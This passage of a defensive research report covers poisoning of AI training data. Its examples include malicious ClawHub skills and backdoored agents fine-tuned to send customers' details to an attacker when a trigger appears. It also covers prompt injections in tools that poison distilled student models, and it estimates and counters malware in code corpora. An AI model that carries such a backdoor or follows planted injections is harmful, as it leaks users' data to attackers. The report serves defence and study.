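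ClawHub's official GitHub repository was also a source of residual copies. In February, it backed up the registry and kept skills that the registry had removed. Many people cloned it, according to OpenSourceMalware. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studies 48,682 skills, all obtained from a public Git mirror in March. The registry's public Git history later became unavailable, but this doesn't affect copies that people had already made.

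Koc and colleagues have since published the text of 67,453 skills on Hugging Face, split into training and test sets. They removed passwords and similar secrets but kept the skills that ClawHub considers malicious, so that others can develop better detectors. These skills are labeled, so anyone who uses the data can easily leave them out if they check the labels.

### A young registry with automatic screening

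Beurer-Kellner and colleagues compare the skill ecosystem to the "Wild West" of early npm and PyPI, but malicious uploads appeared sooner in the skill ecosystem. PyPI opened in 2003 and npm in 2010, while the oldest malicious package in Ohm and colleagues' collection is from 2015. ClawHub had hundreds of malicious skills within weeks of becoming popular. At the time, publishing there required only a SKILL.md file and an account more than a week old.

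However, ClawHub introduced screening much earlier in its life than PyPI or npm. OpenClaw announced in February 2026 that VirusTotal would check every skill. ClawHub automatically approves skills that look harmless, adds a warning to suspicious ones, and blocks downloads of those judged malicious. It also rescans all active skills daily. In 2020, ten or more years after they opened, PyPI and npm still had little or no review of packages before publication.

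This screening produces too many warnings and still misses malware. By the end of May, ClawHub had classified 25,504 skills as suspicious, or 38% of those in Koc and colleagues' dataset. Its three scanners rarely agreed, and 82% of flagged skills were flagged by only one of them. *MalSkills* found 262 malicious skills in three registries that advertise security checks.

Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, compared ClawHub's scanners with human judgement on a sample of 180 skills. Individual scanners caught between 22% and 61% of the skills that the reviewers thought needed a closer look. That category is broader than malware, and the sample came from only 276 skills whose files the researchers could match exactly, so these figures may not apply to malware in the whole registry.

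Users provide little additional help, since 78% of the listings had neither a star nor a comment in June. Skills that hardly anyone uses also lack the protection that popularity gave litellm.

### Poisoning recorded sessions

BadAgent, a 2024 study, planted backdoors in agents by fine-tuning them on poisoned examples. Boisvert and colleagues later examined how few examples this takes and whether an attacker can create them without access to the dataset.

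They first added poisoned sessions to 4,000 recorded sessions of a shopping assistant that used tools. In each poisoned session, the agent came across a trigger and then sent the customer's details to an attacker. Models with 7 billion parameters learned the following behaviour:

| Training data | Poisoned examples | Agent leaked data when it saw the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping assistant, 4,000 sessions | 40 | 0% |
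| Shopping assistant, 4,000 sessions | 80 | 1% |
| Shopping assistant, 4,000 sessions | 100 | 97% |
| Web browsing, 45,000 steps | 454 | 99% |

For web browsing, the attack needed at least about 225 poisoned steps to have any effect. The browsing dataset was eleven times as large as the other, but the attack needed only about three to five times as many poisoned examples. As in Wang and colleagues' experiment with code, clean data therefore gave less protection than it would if an attacker had to poison a fixed share of the dataset. The comparison is rough because the two datasets contain different kinds of examples.

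In the second experiment, the attacker had no access to the training data and controlled only a tool or some web pages. The attacker put prompt injections in them to make the teacher model leak data. When the teacher did so, its session could enter the set used to train a smaller "student" model.

This produced 200 poisoned examples among 4,000 for the shopping assistant and 1,242 among 54,000 for web browsing. The students later followed the same injection in 100% and 92% of tests, respectively. Boisvert and colleagues also tested the injection on agents whose models had never seen it in training, and it succeeded only 17% and 41% of the time.

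The browsing experiment is more realistic than most of those on code models, because the poisoned sessions had to get through two automatic steps that were meant to keep only sensible sessions, though neither checked for attacks. One model inferred the goal of each session, and another rejected sessions that didn't fit their goal.

Four safety models that did look for harmful content also performed badly. The best one caught 69% of the poisoned browsing examples without false alarms, but would have left more than 370 in the data. On the shopping sessions, the model that caught the most poisoned sessions found only 21% of them and wrongly flagged half of the harmless ones. It would have left 158 poisoned sessions, more than the 100 that were enough in the first experiment.

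Further training didn't remove the backdoor. Three rounds of reinforcement learning on clean shopping tasks raised the agent's completion rate from 35% to 45%, but the agent still leaked data almost every time it saw the trigger. The reward depended only on whether the agent completed the task, and leaking data didn't prevent that.

With 200 poisoned sessions, the attack succeeded about 47% of the time on a model with 3 billion parameters and almost always on models with 7 to 32 billion. These models and the teachers are all small and old by current standards. A newer teacher might ignore more of the injections, which would leave fewer poisoned sessions to learn from.

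Deleting poisoned sessions may not remove the poison from anything already made from them. *SkillJack* (2026) studied agents that turn their past sessions into reusable skills. Skills made from poisoned sessions led to harmful behaviour in 10 of 25 test tasks, and in 8 of 25 after the researchers deleted the sessions. A language model detected all of the poisoned sessions but only 44% of the skills made from them. The experiment changed the agents' stored instructions, not the models themselves, but a corpus builder who rewrites sessions could have the same problem.

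### Sessions that strangers share

Many people also upload recorded agent sessions for others to train on. *Huge Code Datasets*, a collection by the Hugging Face user Knixee, lists eleven datasets for fine-tuning and distillation (training a model on another model's output). It includes The Stack v3 alongside sessions uploaded by individual users. One dataset of 63 sessions has 5,570 downloads. Another, Fable-5-traces, has about 4,670 entries and 46,700 downloads.

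Fable-5-traces is about as large as the shopping dataset that Boisvert and colleagues poisoned. If each entry is one session, 100 poisoned sessions would make up about 2% of it, close to the 2.5% that worked in their experiment. An uploader could include them from the start, without having to get past a crawler or anyone else's filters. There is no sign that any of these datasets is poisoned, and a download doesn't mean someone trained a model on the data.

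Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* explains that the site scans every file whenever a user uploads a change. If the scanner finds a problem, the site warns visitors and advises the owner to remove the file. According to OpenClaw, VirusTotal also checks the hashes of files on Hugging Face, but a hash check can only recognise a file that somebody has analysed before.

Neither check is designed to detect harmful actions in a recorded agent session. If an agent sends a customer's address to the wrong server, the recording is an ordinary text file, and the harmful step may look like any other tool call. A scanner would have to compare that step with what the user had asked for to recognise the harm. A scanner may also flag a harmless session in which an agent investigates malware, because the session may contain text that matches a virus signature.

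### Fewer sources, each with more influence

The history of malware in package registries is a better guide to poisoning in tool-use data than in scraped code. Much like npm and PyPI, tool directories have named publishers, download counts and a way to remove listings, and they distribute software that somebody runs. A malicious server can respond to a dataset builder while the builder is recording, whereas a poisoned code file sits in a repository until a crawler copies it.

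Toucan also draws on few servers, so each supplies many sessions, about 3,100 on average. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned their own models on a selection of 119,300 sessions. Of these, 40,000 contained no tool calls and trained the models to recognise when they lacked the right tool. The other 79,300 average about 160 per server. One malicious server could therefore have contributed more than the 100 poisoned sessions that Boisvert and colleagues needed, if the teacher model followed its instructions often enough. But 160 sessions would have been only about 0.13% of the selection, and nobody has tested whether that many would work in a dataset of that size.

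An attacker could improve these odds by making a server look popular, because Xu and colleagues considered usage figures when choosing servers for their tasks. Attackers on ClawHub have already inflated download counts to make malicious skills appear above legitimate ones. Making one repository more popular would have far less effect in a corpus with files from 173 million repositories.

The same concentration also helps a careful builder, because one person could read the descriptions of 495 tool servers in a few days but could not read the code in 173 million repositories. However, no one seems to have published a search for prompt injections in Toucan or in the popular collections of shared sessions, and the companies behind the leading models disclose little about where their own sessions come from.

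## A worked estimate from registry rates to corpus exposure

Nobody has published a recent count of how many malicious packages someone would collect by copying all of PyPI on a random day, but we can estimate it roughly from PyPI's malware reports and the studies of how long malicious packages go undetected. Most code corpora copy GitHub instead, but comparable figures don't exist for GitHub, so we use PyPI as a proxy.

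### Malware online on a random day

The estimate uses Little's law, a theorem from the study of queues. If things arrive at an average rate λ and stay for an average time W, the average number present is

L = λ × W

A hotel where 20 guests arrive each day and stay for three nights on average has 60 guests on a typical night. This is true whether everyone stays for three nights or most people stay for one and a few stay for months.

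For PyPI, λ is the number of malicious packages uploaded per day and W is their mean exposure time. If each malware report that PyPI processed in 2025 stands for one malicious package, about 5.5 arrive per day. If the mean exposure time were one day, five or six malicious packages would be online at a random moment. If it were 209 days, the mean that Ohm and colleagues found for packages from 2015 to 2019, about 1,145 would be online.

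The true mean today is probably somewhere in between. Suppose that 92% of malicious packages last one day and the other 8% last 209 days. The 92% is only illustrative. It is the share of reports that PyPI handles within a day, which leaves out the time before the report. The mean exposure time is then

0.92 × 1 + 0.08 × 209 ≈ 17.6 days

and a random snapshot contains about 97 malicious packages. About 92 of them are slow ones, so 8% of the uploads account for 95% of the malware in the snapshot.

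PyPI's typical response time therefore has little effect on what a snapshot contains. If the fast packages lasted an hour instead of a day, the snapshot would still contain about 92 malicious packages. Halving the share of slow packages would reduce the number to 51. Fabrice, which stayed on PyPI for 44 months, adds as much to the average snapshot as about 1,340 packages that last one day each.

A mean of 17.6 days is plausible for the recent past. Guo and colleagues (2023) found that 28% of malicious packages had gone undetected for more than two months. Even if all the others were found immediately, the mean would have been at least about 17 days. It has probably fallen since, judging by the trend PyPI (2024) charted. But that chart covers only detected malware, and a few packages that are still undetected could raise the mean considerably.

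Little's law can also estimate average exposure time from the number of malicious packages online and the rate at which they arrive. The 2020 scan of PyPI, npm and RubyGems found seven unreported malicious packages on PyPI, which had removed 65 projects in 2019. At that rate of arrival, seven packages online would mean an average exposure of 39 days. The 209-day mean from Ohm and colleagues' sample would have left about 37 packages for the scan to find. The difference probably arises partly because the scan missed packages and partly because the sample contains too many long-lived ones.

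Malware in a snapshot also tends to have a long time left before anyone finds it. Long-lived packages are online on more days, so a random snapshot is more likely to include them. The exposure times in Ohm and colleagues' sample had a standard deviation of 258 days. For packages present at a random moment, the mean total exposure time would be

209 + 258² / 209 ≈ 527 days

On average, half of that time is still to come, so a corpus builder who checked a snapshot against that day's lists of known malware would miss packages that people discover an average of almost nine months later.

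### After deduplication and scanning

A corpus builder normally removes near-duplicates and may also scan for malware. The number of malicious packages left is

N = λ × W × d × m

where d is the share that survives near-deduplication and m is the share that the scanner misses.

Several studies suggest that d is between a fifth and a third if the builder keeps one item per group. Guo and colleagues' later study found 27 distinct malicious snippets for every 100 packages. Keeping one package from each of Ohm and colleagues' 21 clusters, plus the 17 packages outside any cluster, would leave 22% of their sample. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* extracted 17,285 pieces of malicious code, of which 5,699 (33%) were unique. However, none of these studies measured similarity the way a corpus builder does. Zhou and colleagues used a much looser measure and sorted 2,915 PyPI packages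 into only 25 groups, which would make d less than 1%.

d also depends on the corpus builder's deduplication rule. Keeping half of each group, as Tu and colleagues do, would leave 55% to 61% of Ohm and colleagues' packages. For anyone who trains on the full version of The Stack v3 without deduplicating it first, d is 100%.

The estimate of m comes from the study of npm detectors, which compared 11 tools on 6,420 malicious package versions and 7,288 popular harmless packages. GuardDog, the best of the conventional tools, missed 10% of the malware. IntelGuard, which gives a language model examples of known malware for comparison, missed 6%, and the tool with the lowest recall missed 56%. One tool missed 1.3%, but it also flagged 86% of the harmless packages.

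These cases use a d of 27% and GuardDog's 10% for m:

| Case | Arrivals per day | Mean exposure time | Online at a random moment | Left after near-deduplication | Left after scanning too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All last one day | 5.5 | 1 day | 5 | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| 92% last one day, 8% last 209 days | 5.5 | 17.6 days | 97 | 26 | 2.6 |
| 96% last one day, 4% last 209 days | 5.5 | 9.3 days | 51 | 14 | 1.4 |
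| Only as many arrivals as Montaruli and colleagues' detector caught | 2.5 | 17.6 days | 44 | 12 | 1.2 |
| As many arrivals as PyPI's removals in 2021 | 74 | 17.6 days | 1,305 | 349 | 35 |
| All last 209 days | 5.5 | 209 days | 1,145 | 306 | 31 |

The lower arrival rate comes from Montaruli and colleagues' 37-day trial. The figures for 2021 are almost certainly too high, because most of the packages removed that year were dependency-confusion packages, which administrators can remove in bulk. These packages probably don't last 17.6 days on average, and deduplication would remove more than 73% of them if they shared most of their code.

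An average can also differ greatly from what a builder gets on a particular day. In March 2024, PyPI temporarily stopped accepting new packages because of a mass upload of typosquats. If a campaign puts 500 packages online for the same single day, it adds only 1.4 to the average over a year, but a builder who copies PyPI that day gets all 500.

Rough figures for GitHub suggest a much larger number. PolinRider infected roughly 185 more repositories per day in autumn 2026. If each infection lasted 18 days, the upper limit for the infected Go module, about 3,300 infected repositories would be online at once, though deduplication would remove much of the malware.

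### Corpora that include old versions

Little's law gives the number of malicious items in a snapshot, but some newer corpora contain every version of every file. CommitPack, for example, contains the code before and after each of 57.7 million changes. If an owner removes malicious code with an ordinary edit, the infected version stays in the repository's history.

For these corpora, the length of the history replaces the exposure time. At 5.5 infections per day, a full five-year history could contain about 10,000 infected versions, even if a snapshot contained only 97. This applies to code that owners clean up, but not to repositories that GitHub deletes, since a later crawler can't collect their history.

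Deduplication doesn't reliably remove the infected versions. In *Git History Is a Pangenome*, Chopra (2026) ran BigCode's code deduplication script on the histories of 306 randomly chosen repositories. The script removed most of the repetition but kept the current version of only about half of the files, because it chose between versions without looking at their dates. The median file had five versions. If all five are similar and one is infected, the script has about a one in five chance of keeping the infected one. When Chopra sorted the versions from newest to oldest beforehand, the script kept the current version of 94% of the files. Sorting this way would also remove most of the infected versions that owners had since cleaned.

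### Why 250 malicious packages are not a backdoor

In two of the table's cases, more than 250 packages remain after deduplication, and Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to plant a backdoor. But registry malware would be very unlikely to create a backdoor by accident.

Each of Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens. Only the trigger was the same in every document, so the model had 250 examples from which to learn that gibberish follows it.

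Malicious packages come from many uncoordinated attackers, but the packages have some behaviour in common. In the study of npm detectors, 65% of the malicious versions collected data and sent it to a server. However, the packages share no trigger, and harmless installation scripts far outnumber malicious ones in a corpus.

The units also differ, because Souly and colleagues counted documents and the table gives numbers of packages. A malicious PyPI package has about two Python files on average, and one of them may be harmless.

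The comparison is more useful for judging how much work a deliberate attack would take. PyPI receives about 250 malware reports every six and a half weeks, so attackers already publish as many separate items in that time as the experiment needed.

### Random and predictable snapshots

All these estimates assume that the snapshot comes at a random time. Suppose a builder copies a source once a year, and an attacker uploads 250 files at random times during that year. With a mean exposure time of 17.6 days, each file has about a 5% chance of being online when the builder copies the source, so the builder would copy about 12 of the 250.

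If the attacker can predict the date of the builder's copy, the average exposure time is of little use, because a file only has to stay online from its upload until then. If that is a few hours and most files last a day, the builder would get nearly all 250, missing only those that moderators find within those hours.

In Carlini and colleagues' study of Wikipedia, editors took 2.5 hours on average to detect vandalism. With two snapshots a month, a malicious edit made at a random time would have had about a 0.7% chance of getting into one. Carlini and colleagues estimated a 6.5% chance for well-timed edits, more than nine times as high.

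Their 6.5% estimate is deliberately cautious. About 32% of the edits that editors undid had lasted more than an hour, long enough to cover a typical error in predicting when a page would be copied. They reached the lower figure by counting an edit as a failure if it might have come too late to be copied, and by assuming the longest plausible wait before copying for the rest.

### Which way the errors go

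Several assumptions in the estimate are doubtful, and most of the errors would make it too low:

| Assumption | Problem | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Each report stands for one malicious package | Some reports are duplicates or mistakes | Too high |
| People report all malicious packages | Some malware remains undiscovered | Too low |
| Slow packages last 209 days | The sample favours long-lived packages, but leaves out those still undetected | Unclear |
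| 92% of packages last one day | The figure excludes the time before the first report | Probably too low |
| A snapshot contains as many near-copies as a collection built up over years | Fewer packages from the same campaign are online at once | Too low |
| Scanners miss 10% of the malware | The test used malware that people had already found | Too low |
| Malware lasts as long on GitHub as on PyPI | Hardly anyone runs the code in most repositories | Probably too low |

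Mistaken reports could inflate the estimate. In the study of npm detectors, three experts reviewed 7,787 versions that earlier datasets or security advisories had labeled malicious. They rejected that label for 1,367 of them, or 18%. If the same share of PyPI's reports were wrong, the estimate of 97 would fall to about 80.

The error from the scanner is harder to quantify. Most malware in a snapshot is there because it went undetected for months, so it may be unusually hard to recognise. In the test on npm packages, the tools caught an average of only 53% of the malware that used techniques to resist analysis. A scanner can also become outdated. One tool's recall fell from 87% on malware from 2021 to 39% on malware from 2023, as attackers switched to shorter code that looked more like ordinary packages.

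### Poison without victims

The most serious problem is applying these exposure times to deliberate poison. People often find malicious packages because the packages harm somebody, as in the litellm attack. A file written to influence a language model needn't steal passwords or disrupt the computers of people who download or run it, so they may have nothing to report.

Researchers who scan for malware would probably not find poisoned training data either. The experts who reviewed the npm packages looked for operations on processes, memory and data, because malicious behaviour nearly always involves them. Poison could be a comment or a harmless function without any of these operations. Carlini and colleagues see a similar limit to moderation on Wikipedia, where an edit could affect a model and still look valid to a human reviewer.

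If poison arrived at the same rate as malware but all of it lasted as long as the slow packages, a snapshot would contain about 1,145 poisoned items instead of 97. Even this might be too low, because the slow packages eventually harmed someone or caught a researcher's attention, and poison might do neither until a model had learned from it. Users might then notice the model behaving strangely, but they would have to trace the behaviour to a few files among billions.

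Little's law stops being useful if nobody ever removes the poisoned files, because their number only grows and there is no average exposure time. If someone uploaded 250 files once, all 250 would stay available to every crawler for as long as the repositories existed. Only deduplication and filtering would then determine how many reached a model.

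## Which registry defences carry over to training data

Registry defences mostly depend on somebody noticing malware and everyone else then being able to avoid it. Both are harder with training data, since poison may harm nobody until a model has learned from it, and a corpus keeps its copy of a file even if the original is fixed or deleted. But a corpus builder has more time than a developer who needs an update today, and can discard millions of files without anyone missing them.

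### Cooldowns

A cooldown protects developers by delaying their use of a new release until other people have used it. Renovate, which updates a project's dependencies automatically, introduced one in 2019 because npm lets package authors withdraw a package within 72 hours, which could break projects that had already adopted it. Security became the main motive in 2025, when GitHub added a cooldown option to Dependabot, its updating tool, and several package managers began to offer one.

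In *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026) examined 1,462 popular projects that use Dependabot and found that only 135 had tried a cooldown by the end of April 2026. The usual setting was seven days. One project had got the name of the setting wrong, so its four-day cooldown had no effect. In July, Dependabot began delaying version updates by three days by default, according to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026). Security updates still go out immediately.

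Tanaka and colleagues leave whether cooldowns work to later studies, so the evidence comes from looking back at known attacks. *Package managers need to cool down* (2026) reports that William Woodruff, who has worked on PyPI's security features, reviewed ten attacks and found that eight had lasted less than a week. JFrog's *N-Day Hijack* (2023) lists five incidents, two detected after a few hours and the others after two, five and eight days. A three-day cooldown would have stopped three of these attacks, and a seven-day cooldown would have stopped four. JFrog recommends a 14-day cooldown and sells a product with a ready-made rule for it.

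These reviews cover famous attacks on popular packages, which people tend to find fastest. A corpus builder has to worry about the slow ones. In the middle case of the earlier estimate, 5.5 malicious packages arrive on PyPI each day, of which 92% last one day and 8% last 209 days. A three-day cooldown would protect a developer who always installs new releases from 92% of them. But a random snapshot contains 97 malicious packages, most of them old, and a three-day cooldown would exclude only about six:

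| Length of the wait | Short-lived packages excluded | Long-lived packages excluded | Malicious packages left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 97 |
| 3 days | 5 | 1 | 91 |
| 7 days | 5 | 3 | 89 |
| 90 days | 5 | 40 | 52 |
| 1 year | 5 | 92 | 0 |

The results are the same whether the builder skips packages younger than the wait or takes the snapshot first and later drops any packages that have disappeared. The zero in the last row depends on the assumption that no package stays up longer than 209 days. Fabrice, which stayed on PyPI for 44 months, would probably have survived a one-year wait.

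A corpus therefore needs a delay of months, which its builder can usually tolerate. The main drawback is that the model knows less about recent projects and may invent names for them.

Hugging Face released The Stack v3 almost a year after the crawl, though it didn't intend the delay as a defence. Before the release, it could have checked which repositories still existed and dropped the rest. The study of fake stars suggests this would help, since 90% of the repositories with suspicious stars had disappeared from GitHub by January 2025, compared with 5% of ordinary popular ones. Most of the dropped repositories would still be harmless, because harmless repositories are so much more common. But a corpus can lose 5% of its material without much harm, and some developers who deleted their code would presumably be glad that it was left out.

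A second check should also cover repositories that still exist, because the owner of a hijacked repository often cleans it instead of deleting it. The builder could accept a file only if the second crawl finds the same version on the main branch. This would exclude short-lived infections, but also every harmless file edited between the crawls. For those files, the builder could use an older version that had already passed a check.

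The builder also needs reliable dates. PyPI and npm record the time of each upload themselves, but attackers can forge commit dates. Hugging Face warns that the file dates in version 3 are "only as accurate as the GitHub metadata". The dates of the builder's own crawls and independent records such as GH Archive would be safer.

*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* objects that developers who wait to install new releases rely on others to install the malware first. It proposes that registries instead hold every new release in a queue for a few days, so the maintainer of a hijacked package could spot an unauthorized release before anyone installed it. The free-rider objection applies little to corpus builders, because a crawler that copies a file on its first day wouldn't detect anything wrong with it, so waiting doesn't hinder detection.

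However, waiting helps only if somebody finds the problem in the meantime. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* says that cooldowns do little against backdoors that attackers leave dormant in a release. Poison aimed at a model is similarly dormant until someone trains on it.

### Advisories as blocklists

Security databases publish advisories about known malicious packages, and developers' tools check a project's packages against these advisories. GitHub's advisory database added more than 6,500 malware advisories for npm in the year to May 2026, or about 18 a day. At that rate, roughly 6,000 appeared between the crawl for The Stack v3 and the dataset's release.

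A corpus builder could check an old snapshot against these lists, and the check would improve as the lists grow. In the middle case of the earlier estimate, people discover the malware in a random snapshot about 99 days after the crawl on average, and the last of it after almost seven months. A list from a year after the crawl would therefore be far more useful than one from the day of the crawl.

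Matching advisories to files in a code corpus is hard because advisories usually identify a package by its name and version, while a corpus identifies a file by its repository and contents. Connecting them requires the malicious files, which the registry has normally deleted. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* recovered 4,547 deleted versions from mirrors, so surviving copies can help clean a corpus. npm also replaces many malicious packages with a placeholder version called "0.0.1-security", which at least keeps their names recognisable.

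Once a builder has the files, they can hash them and look up the hashes in the full version of The Stack v3. A hijacked package consists mostly of the legitimate project's own files, so deleting every match would remove much of that project from the corpus. Deleting whole groups of near-duplicates causes a similar problem, because an infected file and its clean original often belong to the same group. It would be better to remove only the infected version and keep a clean one.

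Package advisories also miss most malicious repositories. For a campaign such as PolinRider, a builder would have to collect the names of infected repositories from security companies' reports. Deliberate poison that looks like ordinary code may never appear in an advisory.

### Scanners and false alarms

PyPI began a trial of malware scanning in 2020 and stopped it two years later because it raised too many false alarms, according to Montaruli and colleagues. Its administrators could spare about 20 minutes a week to review alerts, enough for 20 alerts at a minute each.

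Users can make Montaruli and colleagues' detector stricter or more lenient, depending on how many false alarms they will accept. The table shows its results for 37 days of PyPI releases. The last column applies the same false-positive rates to the 654 million files that Lozhkov and colleagues scanned for The Stack v2.

| Highest false-positive rate allowed | Share of 216 malicious releases caught | Weekly time to review false alarms | Harmless files lost from 654 million |
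|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 43% | 15 minutes | 654,000 |
| 1% | 83% | 2.5 hours | 6.5 million |
| 10% | 91% | 29 hours | 65 million |
| 30% | 96% | 87 hours | 196 million |

Only the first row is practical for PyPI. On a registry, a false alarm can block a legitimate release that people are waiting for, so somebody has to check each flagged file. Checking 654,000 files at a minute each would take one person more than five years of full-time work. A corpus builder can delete everything the detector flags without checking it, because no user is harmed if a harmless file is missing.

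A false-positive rate of 1% looks like a good choice for a corpus. It nearly doubles the share of malware caught, and it discards far less data than The Stack v3's quality filters and size limits, which removed 84% of what remained after deduplication. Raising the rate from 1% to 10% catches only another seven percentage points of the malware and discards ten times as many harmless files.

These rates come from whole package releases, and a detector may do worse on single files. The harmless files it flags tend to be programs that run commands, encode data or contact servers for legitimate reasons. Removing too many of them from the training data may make the model worse at writing installers and network tools.

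The choice of detector matters most for new malware. Guo and colleagues compared GuardDog with their own detector, PyGuard:

| | GuardDog | PyGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Recall on the original test packages | 94% | 99% |
| Recall on newer packages | 68% | 94% |
| Harmless newer packages wrongly flagged | 69 | 5 |

GuardDog relies on fixed rules. In the tests on npm packages, two of its 22 rules produced over 90% of its detections, one for suspicious install scripts and the other for suspicious links. Poison in an ordinary source file can work without an install script or a link, so it need not trigger either rule.

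PyGuard instead represents a program as a sequence of actions, such as reading a sensitive file, encoding it and sending it to a server. It compares the sequence with 304 patterns that Guo and colleagues extracted from malware and from harmless code that earlier scanners had wrongly flagged. A language model classifies unclear cases using similar examples. PyGuard's developers ran this comparison themselves, and it included only known malware.

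Simply asking a language model whether code is malicious works less well. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 caught 79% of the newer malware, but it also flagged 637 of 1,019 harmless packages whose code Guo and colleagues had scrambled. In the npm tests, a detector called SocketAI caught 44% of the malware, while IntelGuard caught 94% using the same smaller model. SocketAI prompts the model to judge the code and then challenge its own conclusions, but unlike IntelGuard, it doesn't show the model known malware for comparison.

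Scanning time is a smaller obstacle than accuracy. GuardDog took 2.55 seconds per package in the npm tests. If an average repository takes as long, a thousand machines could scan the 173 million repositories in The Stack v3's training set in about five days. SocketAI, the slowest detector timed in those tests, would need about 290 days.

All of these scanners look for malware, but a poisoner may only want a model to write insecure code. Malware rules offer little help against that. For example, a web page that displays a visitor's input without checking it is insecure, but it runs no suspicious commands and contacts no strange server. Datadog's *Dependency cooldowns* notes that code with accidental security flaws also passes through any cooldown.

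Other tools do search for security flaws, though attacks such as CodeBreaker can evade them. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* reports that newer models such as GPT-5 recognise some examples that GPT-4 missed, so old snapshots are worth scanning again whenever better tools appear. But a scan for insecure code would probably flag far more than 1% of the files, because programmers often write insecure code by accident.

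### User reports and quarantine

PyPI lets anyone report a project as malware. Reports from trusted reporters can trigger an automatic quarantine, which stops people from installing the project while administrators investigate. For litellm, the reports came because people were running the malware.

A corpus has no such users before training, but its maintainers could still copy the idea of trusted reporters by letting a small group of researchers submit hashes of suspicious files. They could leave matching files out of the next release until somebody has reviewed them. A single report could be enough, because a mistaken quarantine does less damage in a corpus than on a registry. The maintainers would still have to limit who can report, or a company could try to get a competitor's library removed from the training data.

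The Stack already has part of the process needed to remove reported code. Developers can ask Hugging Face to remove their own code from version 3, and later patch releases leave it out, as *Fresh Data for Coding Models* explains. Hugging Face would mainly need to accept reports about other people's code as well.

### Proof of where code comes from

PyPI has required two-factor login for publishing since the beginning of 2024. It also offers trusted publishing, which gives a project's build system a short-lived credential for each release, so there is no long-lived token for an attacker to steal. According to PyPI, more than 20% of file uploads in 2025 used trusted publishing, and 17% of uploads included an attestation.

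These three measures can fail even when a project uses all of them. Within six minutes in May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). Endor Labs' *Shai-Hulud compromises the TanStack ecosystem* says that every maintainer used two-factor login, and that the project had trusted publishing and signed every release. The malicious versions also had valid attestations.

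The attackers ran their own code inside TanStack's build system. *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), from SLSA, the project that maintains a standard for attestations, explains that an attestation records what the build system observed. Here the record was accurate, but the build was compromised. SLSA's Build Level 3 requires build systems to isolate builds from one another, which should prevent one from tampering with the next.

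Account security helps protect a corpus builder from hijacked repositories, but not from a poisoner who uploads new files from their own account. That poisoner could also get genuine attestations for a package. A builder who accepted only PyPI uploads with attestations would have excluded 83% of uploads in 2025 and still let this poisoner in.

Attestations can show which commit a release came from, so a corpus builder could copy that commit instead of whatever is on the main branch on the day of the crawl. A corpus built this way would have avoided PolinRider infections that never reached PyPI. The method works only for code published as a package with an attestation, which rules out most of GitHub. It also would not have stopped ChainDrop, whose infected release came from the main branch.

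PyPI points out that users can also tell from a missing attestation that a release did not go through a project's usual publishing process. Similarly, a corpus builder could set aside unsigned commits in a repository whose owner normally signs commits.

PyPI also regularly checks for expired domains, because someone who buys the domain of a maintainer's email address can receive the maintainer's password-reset messages. The same kind of check is well suited to datasets made of links, whose maintainers could drop links to any domain that expires. This would make it harder to carry out the split-view poisoning that Carlini and colleagues described.

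### Hashes

A developer can use a lock file to record the exact version and hash of every package in a project. If someone later changes the package, the hash no longer matches and the installer rejects it. PyPI recommends lock files with hashes and warns that a plain list of version numbers is not enough.

Hashes work just as well for training data, but they also preserve any poison that the builder collected.

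Removing a malicious version from a registry gives later users some protection, because installation normally fails if a lock file names that version. Deleting a repository from GitHub doesn't protect users of The Stack v3 in this way, because the dataset includes the files themselves. Version 2 was more like a registry because users downloaded the files from Software Heritage, which could have prevented later downloads of a poisoned file by removing it from the archive.

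Hashes are also a weak way to find poisoned files, since changing a single character gives a file a new hash. In the training version of The Stack v3, Hugging Face replaces passwords and personal data with placeholders, so a malicious file that contained an email address, for example, would no longer match its original hash. Somebody cleaning the training set would have to find the file in the full corpus and then use its repository and path to locate it in the training set.

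### Package names

PyPI now flags possible typosquats when somebody creates a project. This makes sense for a registry, because most malicious packages in Ohm and colleagues' sample imitated an existing name. But a crawler doesn't choose repositories by name, so someone poisoning training data doesn't need to imitate one.

The check is more useful for the installation commands in documentation, tutorials and README files. A corpus builder could extract the package names from these commands and compare them with lists of known malicious packages and close misspellings of popular ones. This also avoids the difficulty of matching hashes, because advisories already contain the package names.

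Some harmless files would also match, such as a security company's warning about the same package. If the builder deleted those too, the model would be less likely to know that the package is dangerous. A better solution would be to remove the name only from instructions to install the package.

Names matter in tool-use data as they do on a registry, because a dataset builder or teacher model chooses tools partly by their names and descriptions. The malicious skill that posed as ClawHub's official command-line tool could have fooled either. Comparing the names of a few hundred tools with those of well-known services would take little effort.

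### After training

PyPI can stop new installations by removing a package. A dataset's maintainers can remove a file from the next release, but people may keep using the old one. To prevent this, The Stack's earlier terms required users to agree to move to the newest usable version after removals, according to Wind River's copy of the *Terms of Use for The Stack*. Anyone who shared the dataset also had to pass the terms on, according to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for The Stack*. These terms were meant for developers who wanted their code removed, but they would work equally well for poisoned files if users complied.

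The most certain fix for a model already trained on poisoned files is to retrain it without them. For a small fine-tuned model, this takes little compute. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs* reports training 117 models in about 2,800 hours on a single Nvidia H100 AI chip, or about a day per model.

Repeating the pretraining takes far more computation. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. The largest model in Souly and colleagues' experiment had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens, which required about 2 × 10²² operations. One H100 chip, running at a realistic 400 trillion operations a second, would take about 14,000 hours to repeat that training. Training the leading commercial models takes vastly more computation.

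Developers save copies of a model during training, so they might not have to start over if they find poisoned data. If 250 poisoned documents are spread at random, the first usually appears within the first 0.4% of training, so almost every saved copy will have been trained on some of them. But a copy from a quarter of the way through would have been trained on only about 60, and 100 were too few to plant the backdoor. Continuing from that copy with clean data might be enough to avoid the backdoor, though nobody seems to have tested this.

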